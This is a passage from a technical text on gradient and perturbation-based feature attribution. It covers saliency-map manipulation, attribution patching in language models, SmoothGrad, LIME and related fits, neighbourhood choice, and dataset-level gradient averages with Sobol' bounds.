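Ghorbani and colleagues say that the method has not failed. Each map correctly gives the sensitivities at its own image, and the maps differ because the network's slopes differ between the two images. It would be a mistake to apply the first map to the second image, or to any change as large as the difference between the two.

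Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose which map an altered image produces. They used gradient descent to alter a photograph of a dog until its map matched the map of a cat, while a second term in the loss kept the network's output close to the original. Their main experiment used 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The network's predicted class never changed, and its output typically moved by about 0.001.

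Their explanation is geometric. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output alone but turns the gradient wherever the surface bends. For a network with smooth activation functions, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, q).

Here n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature of the surface near p, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path from p to q along the surface. On a strongly folded surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between the two images, so very similar images can have very different gradients. The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is unbounded.

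The bound also requires that the gradient not be too short, because adding even a small perpendicular component to a gradient close to zero changes its direction a great deal. Saturated networks, where the slopes of important inputs have almost vanished, should therefore be especially easy to manipulate.

Dombrowski and colleagues computed the manipulated map with the original ReLU network, so it correctly lists the slopes at the manipulated image. But those slopes are accurate only near that image, which is too narrow a range for most readers of such maps. A doctor looking at a map of a scan wants to know which part of the scan matters, and a map that changes with invisible noise is of little use for that.

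As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues compute the map from a smoothed copy of the network, in which log(1 + e^(βz))/β replaces each ReLU. Lowering β makes this function smoother, and doing so recovered the original maps from manipulated images. The method has a similar effect to averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, but needs only one backward pass.

The smoothed slopes differ from those of the original network. In the example network with β = 1, the slope for x1 at (1, 1) falls from 3 to 2.1. For a step of 0.1, the smoothed slope predicts a rise of 0.21, but the original network's output rises by 0.3. For the step of 2 to x1 = 3, the smoothed slope predicts an output of 6.2 and the exact gradient predicts 8, while the correct output is 6. In this case, smoothing makes the description less accurate close to the input and more accurate further away.

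### Swapping activations in language models

Research on language models offers a direct test of gradients over larger steps. Researchers use activation patching to find out which internal components produce a behaviour, such as completing a fact correctly. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, then copy one component's activation (the numbers it passes on) from one run into the other and recompute the later layers. The effect is the resulting change in a score M, such as the difference between the logits of two answers.

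Each component needs its own run, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching instead. If a is the component's activation and δ is the difference between its activations in the two runs, the estimate is

∇M(a)·δ.

Attribution patching applies the first-order Taylor prediction to an internal activation instead of the input. One backward pass estimates the effect of patching every component, and activation patching measures the true effects for comparison.

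Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, made this comparison in five families of models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts differed by a random token or a swapped name. They write the error as

½·δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H is the Hessian of M with respect to the activation. The remainder is at most L_3·‖δ‖³/6, where L_3 limits how quickly H changes along the step.

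Most of the error was traced to the layers after the component. In three model families, the curvature of the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, which were larger than the errors without the correction.

Adding the true second-order term is more useful, and computing it takes about three times as long as a single backward pass. The corrected estimate can overshoot for large steps, so Zhang and Wang also divide the step into parts and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each. With five parts, they reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. This suggests that the original gradients were correct at the starting point but became inaccurate further along the step. It doesn't show that the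 curvature at the starting point would have been enough, because the method also uses gradients from four later points.

Zhang and Wang propose the ratio |½·δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ| as a warning sign. When it is near 1, the omitted second-order term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it. The ratio is useful only if the activation functions are smooth, as they are in many language models. In a ReLU network, second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, so the ratio for the step from (1, 1) to (3, 1) in the example network would be 0 even though the prediction is wrong by 2.

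The first-order prediction for the effect of replacing a token is ∇f·(e_new − e_old), where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens. The vocabulary fixes the size of this step, so it can't be made smaller to improve accuracy. Some of Zhang and Wang's prompts differ by such a replacement, but their tests change one component at a time. Replacing a token changes many activations together, and the interactions between them add second-order terms. Zhang and Wang's error figures therefore can't be applied to token replacement.

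The errors of attribution patching also follow a pattern. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example. Within one prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign, and if the gradient estimate for a component was wrong on one prompt, it tended to be wrong in the same way on others. Averaging the estimates over many prompts therefore leaves much of the error.

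They use this regularity to correct the estimates. On a single prompt, they measure a sample of components exactly and add the sample's median error to the estimates for the unmeasured components. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On the model Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only to measure the components with the largest estimates.

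To estimate average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues learn a separate correction to the gradient estimates for each component, using a few prompts on which they measured the effects exactly. For attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, this cut the error of the average effects on a fact-completion task by 75% to 79%. Averaging the exact measurements from those few prompts, without using gradients, gave errors 6 to 15 times as large. The uncorrected gradient estimates, though biased, therefore still contained much of the information about each component's effect.

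## One set of scores for a neighbourhood

A gradient is exact at the input where it is computed, but people who read feature scores usually want to know about larger changes, such as a higher income or a slightly different photograph. For such changes, the linear function that best fits the network over a neighbourhood of inputs can be more useful, even if it is less exact at that point. Its slopes serve as the scores, and they depend on the size and shape of the neighbourhood, so someone has to choose both.

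### Averaging the gradient

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to explain why saliency maps look speckled. They altered a photograph gradually, by amounts too small to see, and tracked the partial derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version correctly. An average over nearby images, they argued, would mean more than the slope at any one of them. Their method, SmoothGrad, has three steps:

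1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at the noisy input.
3. Repeat this n times and average the n gradients.

As n grows, the result approaches E[∇f(x + ε)], where E is the average over the noise ε. For the image classifier Inception v3, Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 samples. The ideal noise level varied from image to image. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so they chose these settings to make the pictures legible, not to make predictions accurate.

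For the example network, the average has an exact formula. At (1, 1), noise gives z1 a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation √10·σ, and z2 one with mean −1 and standard deviation √5·σ. The two units are therefore active with probabilities

p1 = Φ(2/(√10·σ)) and p2 = Φ(−1/(√5·σ)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. An active first unit adds (3, 1) to the gradient and an active second unit adds (−2, 4), so the average gradient is (3·p1 − 2·p2, p1 + 4·p2).

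| Noise σ | First unit active | Second unit active | Average gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.0004% | (3.00, 1.00) |
| 0.5 | 90% | 19% | (2.32, 1.64) |
| 1 | 74% | 33% | (1.55, 2.05) |

With little noise, x1 has three times the slope of x2. The slopes are equal at a σ of about 0.73, and above that x2 ranks first. Each row is correct for its own neighbourhood, but the inputs at (1, 1) have no true ranking until someone states how far they may move.

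The ranking can also be wrong when the sample is small. At σ = 1, the two average slopes differ by 0.49. In a single noisy gradient, that difference has a standard deviation of about 2.9, so an average of 50 gradients wrongly puts x1 first in roughly 11% of runs. With 1,000 gradients, this almost never happens.

### Fitting a linear function to the outputs

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier that a person can run, including ones whose internals are hidden. For a text or an image it works as follows:

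1. Divide the input into components that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Create N altered versions by removing random components. A removed patch turns grey.
3. Run the model on every version and record the outputs.
4. Give each version z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
5. Select at most K components with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by minimising Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))².

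In the last formula, g is the linear function and z′ is a list with a 1 for each component present and a 0 for each one removed. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction in under three seconds on a laptop, while each explanation of an Inception prediction took about ten minutes.

A coefficient in this version of LIME measures the effect of a component being present rather than absent, so it is closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity. For tables of numbers, researchers often add noise to the inputs instead. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses LIME with 200 samples, Gaussian noise, a kernel width of 0.1 and ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

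Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues simplify the method further in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). Their Continuous LIME, or C-LIME, draws samples from a Gaussian centred on the input and fits a linear function by ordinary least squares. It has no kernel, because Gaussian samples already cluster around the input, and no limit on the number of non-zero coefficients.

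### Why the two methods agree

SmoothGrad averages slopes and C-LIME fits a line to outputs, yet with enough samples they give the same scores. One input is enough to see why. Let ε be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and choose v and c to minimise

E[(f(a + ε) − c − v·ε)²].

1. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives E[ε·f(a + ε)] − c·E[ε] − v·E[ε²] = 0. Since E[ε] = 0 and E[ε²] = σ², the best slope is v = E[ε·f(a + ε)]/σ².
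2. The Gaussian density p has the derivative p′(ε) = −(ε/σ²)·p(ε). The best slope is therefore −∫ f(a + ε)·p′(ε) dε.
3. Integration by parts moves the derivative from p to f. The boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero faster than f can grow, for any f whose slopes are bounded. This leaves v = ∫ f′(a + ε)·p(ε) dε, which is the average slope.

With several inputs and independent noise, the same steps apply to each input separately. Agarwal and colleagues prove that for noise with any invertible covariance matrix Σ, both methods give Σ⁻¹·cov(a, f(a)), where a is here the noisy input. Step 3 is known as Stein's lemma.

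The argument requires that f have no jumps. ReLU networks meet this requirement because they have kinks but no jumps. A decision tree's output jumps between constant values, so SmoothGrad gives every input a score of zero, while a line fitted across a jump from 0 to 1 still slopes up.

It also requires Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise is uniform between −1 and 1 and f(ε) = max(0, ε − 0.5). The average slope is 0.25, because a quarter of the samples fall on the rising part. The least-squares slope is 0.16, because for uniform noise it is a weighted average of the slopes that gives more weight to those near the middle of the interval.

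### How many samples the scores need

Agarwal and colleagues also calculate how many samples bring the estimated scores close to their expected values. Let G be the largest length that the gradient of f can have. With probability at least 1 − δ, SmoothGrad's scores for d inputs lie within a distance e of their expected values if

n ≥ C·(G/e)²·ln(d/δ),

where C is a fixed constant. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of samples, but the number of inputs barely matters. Going from 10 inputs to the 150,528 of a colour image, at δ = 0.05, less than triples the bound. The corresponding bound for C-LIME is proportional to d·ln(d/δ), so the same change multiplies it by more than 40,000.

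The difference arises because one backward pass returns a slope for every input, whereas one run of the model returns a single number. A linear function with d slopes and a constant has d + 1 unknowns, so fitting it uniquely takes at least d + 1 runs. This is a good reason for LIME to group pixels into patches.

Both bounds are pessimistic. Agarwal and colleagues compared the methods on small networks trained on simulated points, Polish companies' accounts and visits to an online shop. The two sets of scores already agreed at about 100 samples per input point. Lower noise made them converge faster, although the bound for C-LIME grows as σ approaches zero.

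Averaging also limits the instability that Ghorbani and colleagues found in saliency maps. Agarwal and colleagues state that moving the input by a distance r changes the expected scores by at most G·r/(2σ). This limit is slightly too small, because for f(x) = |x|, where G is 1, the average slope near zero changes by about 0.8·r/σ. Their proof supports a limit of G·r/σ. Doubling the noise still halves this limit, but the scores then describe a wider neighbourhood.

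### Eight methods as one kind of fit

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) extend this connection to eight methods. They define an explanation as the solution of

g* = the g in 𝒢 that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x_0, ξ)],

and three choices determine it. The neighbourhood is a distribution of random numbers ξ together with a rule for combining them with the input x_0. The model class 𝒢 contains the functions simple enough to serve as explanations, here the linear ones. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g, and it must be zero throughout the neighbourhood only if f and g agree there.

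For methods based on gradients, they use the gradient-matching loss, the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. A linear function has the same gradient w everywhere, so with added noise the quantity to minimise is

E[‖∇f(x_0 + ξ) − w‖²].

The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the best w under gradient matching is the average gradient. This is exactly SmoothGrad on any given set of samples. Minimizing squared error in the outputs instead gives C-LIME, which equals SmoothGrad only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Gradient matching does not determine the constant term, since adding 5 to f changes none of its slopes.

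| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x_0 plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x_0 plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x_0 plus Gaussian noise, as σ tends to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | x_0 times a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | x_0 times a number between a and 1, as a tends to 1 | Gradient matching |
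| LIME | x_0 with random inputs set to zero, weighted by closeness to x_0 | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP computed by a linear fit) | x_0 with random inputs set to zero, with weights from SHAP's formula | Squared error |
| Occlusion (the drop in output when one input is set to zero) | x_0 with one input set to zero | Squared error |

For a linear model, the first three methods recover the coefficients w. The other five return w_i·x_i, because the g they fit takes ξ as its input instead of the altered x_0. The table reproduces the division between sensitivities and contributions. It excludes methods that alter the backward pass, such as guided backpropagation. It also excludes saliency maps that discard the signs, because non-negative slopes can't match a function that decreases.

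Han and colleagues checked the correspondence on datasets about life expectancy (2,938 observations, 20 features) and home-equity credit (9,871 applications, 24 features). For each dataset they trained a linear or logistic model and three neural networks, with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers of eight units each. They explained 100 test predictions per model, using 1,000 samples for each sampling-based explanation. Fitting g directly gave scores close to those from the corresponding method's standard software.

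They then tested which scores best identify unimportant features by changing the lowest-ranked ones and measuring how little the output moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. So which method does best can depend on the kind of change used in the test.

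Han and colleagues present this as an illustration of their no-free-lunch theorem, but a linear model would produce the same pattern. Setting x_i to zero changes a linear model's output by w_i·x_i, and adding noise to x_i changes it by w_i times the noise. The networks in these experiments may have been close to linear. On the credit data, all three had a test accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. On the life expectancy data, their mean squared errors were 8.1 to 8.2 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ for linear regression.

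### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns an explanation g* that fits well in one neighbourhood. Let

d(f, 𝒢) = the smallest value, over all g in 𝒢, of the largest loss at any input.

The quantity d(f, 𝒢) is the largest loss of the best single explanation for the entire input space. However well g* fits its own neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of x_0 is at least d(f, 𝒢).

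To prove this, we can choose the second neighbourhood to be the straight line from x_0 to the input where g* has its largest loss. The largest loss on this line is then the largest loss of g* anywhere. It is at least d(f, 𝒢), because no function in 𝒢 has a worst error smaller than d(f, 𝒢).

For f(x) = |x| with x between −1 and 1, and absolute error as the loss, the best single line is the constant 0.5. It is wrong by at most 0.5, so d(f, 𝒢) is 0.5. The line g*(x) = x is exact at x_0 = 0.5 and at every other positive x. By the theorem, its error must be at least 0.5 somewhere in some neighbourhood, and at x = −1 its error is 2.

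Despite that failure, the line can still be useful to someone whose inputs are always positive. The theorem shows that no linear description of a nonlinear function holds everywhere, but it doesn't limit how good a description can be within a stated scope. The second neighbourhood in the proof may have to include an input that nobody will feed to the network. If f is linear, d(f, 𝒢) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The theorem mainly counts against asking for the best explanation of a prediction without specifying a neighbourhood, which Han and colleagues call futile.

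### Measuring the fit

Every set of samples has a best-fitting line, even if that line fits poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating how well the explanation fits and showing that estimate to the user.

The estimate should use fresh samples. A line with 199 slopes and a constant can match almost any 200 outputs exactly, so a perfect score on the samples used for fitting may mean nothing. Han and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, LIME's implementations do not set samples aside for testing. The procedure is to draw new inputs from the same neighbourhood, run the network on them, and compare its outputs with the line's predictions. Two numbers summarise the comparison: the mean squared error, and the share of variance explained,

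1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the network's outputs).

The second number is needed because the first can be misleading. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) notes that the expected squared error of the best local line can't exceed the model's variance in the neighbourhood. If the network's output hardly varies there, the error will therefore be small even if the line captures none of that variation.

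For the example network at (1, 1), both numbers follow from the formulas for a normal variable cut off at zero:

| Noise σ | Variance of the output | Squared error of the best line | Share explained by the best line | Share explained by the gradient at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.32 | 86% | 76% |
| 1 | 8.81 | 2.20 | 75% | 36% |

The last column uses the first-order prediction 2 + 3·(x1 − 1) + (x2 − 1). At σ = 1, replacing it with a prediction from the average gradient and the average output doubles the share of variance explained. But the prediction from these averages does badly close to the input. At (1, 1) it gives 1.55, while the network outputs 2. In the neighbourhood with σ = 0.1, its squared error is 0.24, more than twice the variance of the output, so the share explained is negative and a constant would predict better. In *REVEL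 Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022) use separate scores for agreement at the input and agreement across the neighbourhood.

A low share of explained variance has two possible causes, one of which is the shape of the network's function. For f(x) = x² around x = 0, the average slope is 0 and the best line explains none of the variance at any σ, although x completely determines the output. The score of zero is a correct average of the positive and negative slopes, but the poor fit is a sign that x may still matter.

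The other cause is a bad estimate of the line, and LIME's weighting makes this more likely. If the samples have a standard deviation of 1 and the kernel width is 0.1, nearly all the samples get a weight close to zero. By a standard formula for the effective number of samples, (Σπ)²/Σπ², 200 samples count as about 20 if there is one input and about 2 if there are two. Widening the kernel, on the other hand, can't extend the neighbourhood beyond the samples. With a width of 4, the weighted samples have a standard deviation of only 0.94.

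Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, offer evidence of both kinds of failure. They compared LIME with two methods that draw samples directly from the desired neighbourhood. LEMON fits a linear function, as LIME does, and their own HF-LIME fits a piecewise linear one. They tested each method on 50,000 new samples. The table gives the root mean squared error for a neural network's predicted probabilities on a wine dataset with 13 features.

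| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 0.106 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default for 13 features) | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

When the target is a probability, a constant prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so LIME's error of 0.811 is worse than the constant's. The network's shape can't explain this, since LEMON's line has an error of 0.339 in the same neighbourhood. LIME probably fitted its line to samples near the data and then had to extrapolate. Most of the gap between LEMON and HF-LIME comes from what any single line must miss. HF-LIME captures some of this by letting the slopes change within the neighbourhood, so it no longer gives one slope per input.

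### Choosing the size

LIME's default kernel width is ¾·√n for n features, which Shrestha and colleagues say is too large to count as local. Nobody has found a rule to replace it. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that a highly non-linear model needs a small width, but that choosing the width is difficult, if not impossible, when the model's shape is unknown.

Fidelity alone is not enough to choose the width of the neighbourhood. In the example network, fidelity is higher at σ = 0.1 than at σ = 1. For any ReLU network, it is perfect when the neighbourhood is small enough to lie within one linear region, but such a neighbourhood covers almost no change of interest. Some methods therefore add a second criterion. OptiLIME, one of many variants in the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), picks the width that best balances fidelity against the stability of the scores from one run to the next.

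It seems better to choose the neighbourhood's size based on the changes that the reader cares about. A borrower who could raise their income by 2,000 dollars this year needs slopes for changes of about that size, and an engineer worried about a noisy sensor needs slopes for changes about as large as the sensor's typical error. The fidelity score then shows whether one line fits well enough for that purpose. If it doesn't, a smaller neighbourhood would leave out some of the changes that matter to the reader, so the honest options are to report the poor fit or to split the neighbourhood. If the purpose isn't known, scores at several sizes are more informative than scores at one, because the ranking can change with size, as it does between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

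### Choosing the shape

Independent noise varies equally in all directions, but real features tend to move together. Suppose that x1 and x2 each have a standard deviation of 1, as in the last row of the earlier table, but a correlation of 0.9. The second unit responds to x1 − 2·x2, which varies much less when the inputs are correlated this way, so the unit is active in 20% of samples instead of 33%. The average gradient becomes (1.69, 1.49), and x1 ranks first again. Agarwal and colleagues' result holds for any invertible covariance matrix, so these averages are still the slopes of the best-fitting line.

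A round neighbourhood can also include inputs on both sides of a boundary where the model's behaviour changes. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, consider a model that equals a_1·x1 + a_2·x2 when x6 is negative and a_3·x3 + a_4·x4 when x6 is positive. They show that LIME and SHAP can give x3 a non-zero score at an input where x6 is negative, even though the model doesn't use x3 there. SmoothGrad does this too. At x6 = −1 with σ = 1, x6 is positive in 16% of the samples, so x3 gets a score of 0.16·a_3.

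Amoukou and Brunel regard such scores as errors. The scores are correct as averages over the neighbourhood, but they will mislead a user who takes them to describe this particular input. Amoukou and Brunel replace the round neighbourhood with groups of observations. For each observation, they measure how much worse the prediction becomes when a model lacks a given feature. They then group observations with similar results and give each one the average scores of its group. A new input joins the group whose members lie closest to it. The groups follow the model's behaviour more closely than a circle can. However, the new scores measure loss of accuracy, not slopes, so they don't predict the effect of changing an input.

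### Noise and unfamiliar inputs

A further objection is that noise creates inputs unlike anything in the data. A photograph covered in random static is an off-distribution input for a network trained on clean photographs. Training has done little to constrain the slopes there, and an average over such inputs may reveal little about how the network handles real ones. The same applies to LIME's grey patches. (It also gives a dishonest developer somewhere to hide behaviour.)

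SmoothGrad's noisy samples lie far from the original image. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, a noisy version of an image with 150,528 values lies about 0.1·√150,528 ≈ 39 from the original. Nearly all the samples lie at almost exactly this distance, because the squared noise averages out over so many values. SmoothGrad's neighbourhood is therefore a thin shell around the image, with practically no samples close to it.

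*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often noisy samples fall outside the range of possible pixel values. With the usual settings (σ at 20% of the range and 50 samples), this happened for all 1,000 test photographs and for 12.62% of pixel values. The paper's method, AdaptGrad, sets the noise for each pixel to its distance from the nearer end of the range divided by about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey pixel gets noise of 0.22, a pixel at 0.1 gets 0.045, and a pure black or white pixel gets none. This keeps most values within range, but the samples are still photographs with static added. The neighbourhood also depends on the image, so AdaptGrad's scores for two photographs describe changes of different sizes.

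Smilkov and colleagues found that training a network on noisy images made its maps clearer, and that computing them with SmoothGrad made them clearer still. This partly addresses the problem because noisy inputs resemble the network's training data, but it is a different network from the one trained without noise. Other researchers draw samples from a generative model of the data. These should look more realistic but will reproduce that model's mistakes. If real inputs occupy only a thin slice of the input space, samples confined to the slice also can't determine the slopes in directions that leave it, because many different linear functions fit those samples equally well.

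### Certifying a region

One can also fix the largest acceptable error and look for the region where a given line stays within it, rather than choose a neighbourhood and measure the average error. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) describes such a region as a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every input, in which the line's prediction stays within a tolerance of the model's output. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) has a similar aim for models that the user can only query. If the model's output can change by at most a known amount per unit of distance, part of the region can be checked without queries.

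For the example network, the linear approximation from the gradient at (1, 1) is exact as long as neither input moves by more than 1/3. If an error of up to 1 is acceptable, the limit rises to 1/2. The worst case is then (1.5, 0.5), where the approximation gives 3 and the network outputs 2.

A box also reveals inputs that a gradient wrongly scores as unimportant. In the earlier example x1 + 500·x2², where x2 has a gradient score of zero at (0, 0), a box with a tolerance of 0.05 is unlimited along x1 but extends only 0.01 from zero along x2. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* reports the same pattern in its experiments. When an explanation wrongly marked a feature as unimportant, the box showed that the explanation did not extend along that feature.

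## One set of scores for a dataset or subgroup

A lender with ten thousand applications wants to know which features a network responds to across all of them, but ten thousand lists of slopes are too many to read. The usual solution is to compute the gradient at every input in the dataset and average the results, much as SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of a single input. The average can be taken over the signed slopes, their absolute values or their squares, and each version measures something different.

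### Three averages

Let E stand for the average over the chosen set of inputs. The three summaries for input i are

- the mean gradient, m_i = E[∂f/∂x_i]
- the mean absolute gradient, μ_i = E[|∂f/∂x_i|]
- the mean squared gradient, ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²].

If x_i rises by a small amount d at every input in the set, the average output rises by about m_i·d, where m_i is the mean gradient for x_i. Statisticians call m_i the average marginal effect and use it to report the results of models such as logistic regression, where the slope of the probability differs from person to person. The earlier classifier p = sigmoid(4x) has a slope of 1 at x = 0 and almost 0 at x = 3. If half of a population is at each point, the average marginal effect is 0.5, so raising everyone's x by 0.01 raises the average probability by about 0.005.

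The mean absolute gradient measures how far individual outputs move, up or down. The mean squared gradient, ν_i for input i, gives steep slopes extra weight, which makes it useful for studying noise. If every input has a small independent error with variance s², the resulting output error has an average variance of about s²·(ν_1 + … + ν_n). All three averages depend on the units, so inputs measured in different units need standardising first.

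The choice can change the ranking. For instance, the inputs of the example network could be spread evenly over the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 2. The network has four gradients there, one for each combination of active units.

| Active hidden units | Share of the square | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | (0, 0) |
| First only | 61% | (3, 1) |
| Second only | 2% | (−2, 4) |
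| Both | 23% | (1, 5) |

| Summary | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient | 2.00 | 1.83 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Mean squared gradient | 5.79 | 6.64 |

The mean squared gradient ranks x2 first because the slope for x2 is 5 in almost a quarter of the square. The other two scores rank x1 first. No input in the square has the gradient (2.00, 1.83).

Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, used squared gradients to select words for explaining a text classifier. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into four topics using 30,346 word features. For each word they took the square root of the mean squared gradient, kept the largest value among the four outputs, and selected the top 1,000 words. If-then rules built on those words matched the network's predictions with an F-score, a combination of precision and recall,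 of 0.79. Choosing words by how informative they were about the correct labels gave 0.80, so gradients had no advantage in this comparison. The rules' inputs were the signs of gradient times input for the class the network had predicted, so some of the agreement may come from the prediction leaking into the rules.

### Cancellation

The mean gradient can be 0 for an input that affects the output, because positive and negative slopes can cancel. This happens for f = x1·x2 when the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The slope with respect to x1 is x2, so its mean is 0, its mean absolute value is 1/2 and its mean square is 1/3. The slope with respect to x2 is x1, so it has the same three values.

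The function's output depends entirely on x1 and x2, but both mean gradients are zero, so the means alone wrongly suggest that it ignores them. Raising x1 raises the output when x2 is positive and lowers it when x2 is negative, and the two effects cancel in the average. Zero is still the correct average marginal effect, since raising x1 slightly for everyone would leave the average output unchanged.

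Reporting the mean squared gradient ν_i alongside the mean gradient m_i shows how much the slope varies, because ν_i − m_i² is the variance of the slope over the dataset. If the variance is zero, the slope is the same at every input and the mean describes it fully. For x1·x2 the variance is 1/3, so the slope varies a great deal around its mean.

Squaring gradients before averaging them prevents cancellation, but a network can still depend on an input whose mean squared gradient is near zero. For example, if the output is sigmoid(4x) and every x in the dataset is close to 3 or −3, the gradient is near zero at every data point, even though the output is close to 1 when x is near 3 and close to 0 when x is near −3.

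### Averaging over prompts in a language model

Sometimes cancellation is useful. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for reading a language model's internal activations that relies on averaging slopes over many contexts. The model keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token and updates it at every layer. The lens uses the slopes of the final layer's residual stream with respect to that of an earlier layer, so these are gradients with respect to activations rather than inputs. For layer ℓ, the average is

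J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final, t′) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)],

where h is the residual stream. The average runs over token positions t, over the same or later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts.

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last steps ranks the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce. The slopes from one prompt would mix this general tendency with how the model uses the activation in that particular prompt. Averaging across prompts preserves effects that recur, while effects that change sign tend to cancel.

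When a prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens returned words such as "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists were mostly uninterpretable. A small entry in J_ℓ is ambiguous in the same way as a mean gradient of zero, because the activation may have no effect or opposite effects in different contexts.

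### A bound on variance-based importance

Engineers who study simulations faced the same cancellation. In the Morris method, they move one input at a time by a fixed step from random starting points, then average the changes in output per unit of input. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, describe how Campolongo and others switched to absolute values to stop the changes from cancelling, and how later researchers replaced the fixed steps with derivatives. Kucherenko and Iooss consider the mean squared gradient the most useful of these measures because it has a proven link to a different kind of importance score.

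That score is the total Sobol' index, which measures how much of the variation in the output involves a given input:

T_i = E[variance of f when only x_i varies] / V.

Here V is the variance of the output when all inputs vary, and E averages over the values at which the other inputs stay fixed. For x1·x2, fixing x2 leaves a variance of x2²/3, which averages to 1/9. V is also 1/9, so T is 1 for both inputs. (The indices can add up to more than 1 because inputs that interact share some of the variance.)

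For independent inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that

T_i ≤ ν_i / (π²·V).

The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the other inputs and subtract from f its average over x_i. The remainder, u(x_i), has a mean of zero and the same slope as f.
2. For any function with a mean of zero on this interval, ∫u² ≤ (1/π²)·∫(u′)². A function can't stray far from its own mean unless it has slopes.
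3. Average both sides over the other inputs. The left side becomes T_i·V and the right side becomes ν_i/π². Dividing by V gives the bound.

An interval from −1 to 1 is twice as wide, which multiplies the right side by 4. For x1·x2 the bound is then 4·(1/3)/(π²/9), or about 1.22, against a true value of 1. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, show that this ratio of 1.22 holds for every function that is linear in x_i. They also derive a bound that gives more weight to slopes in the middle of the interval, and for such functions it equals T_i exactly. (They add that x_i then has the same importance alone as with its interactions, but this fails for x1·x2, where the two indices are 0 and 1.)

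For normally distributed inputs with standard deviation σ_i, they give a bound on each side:

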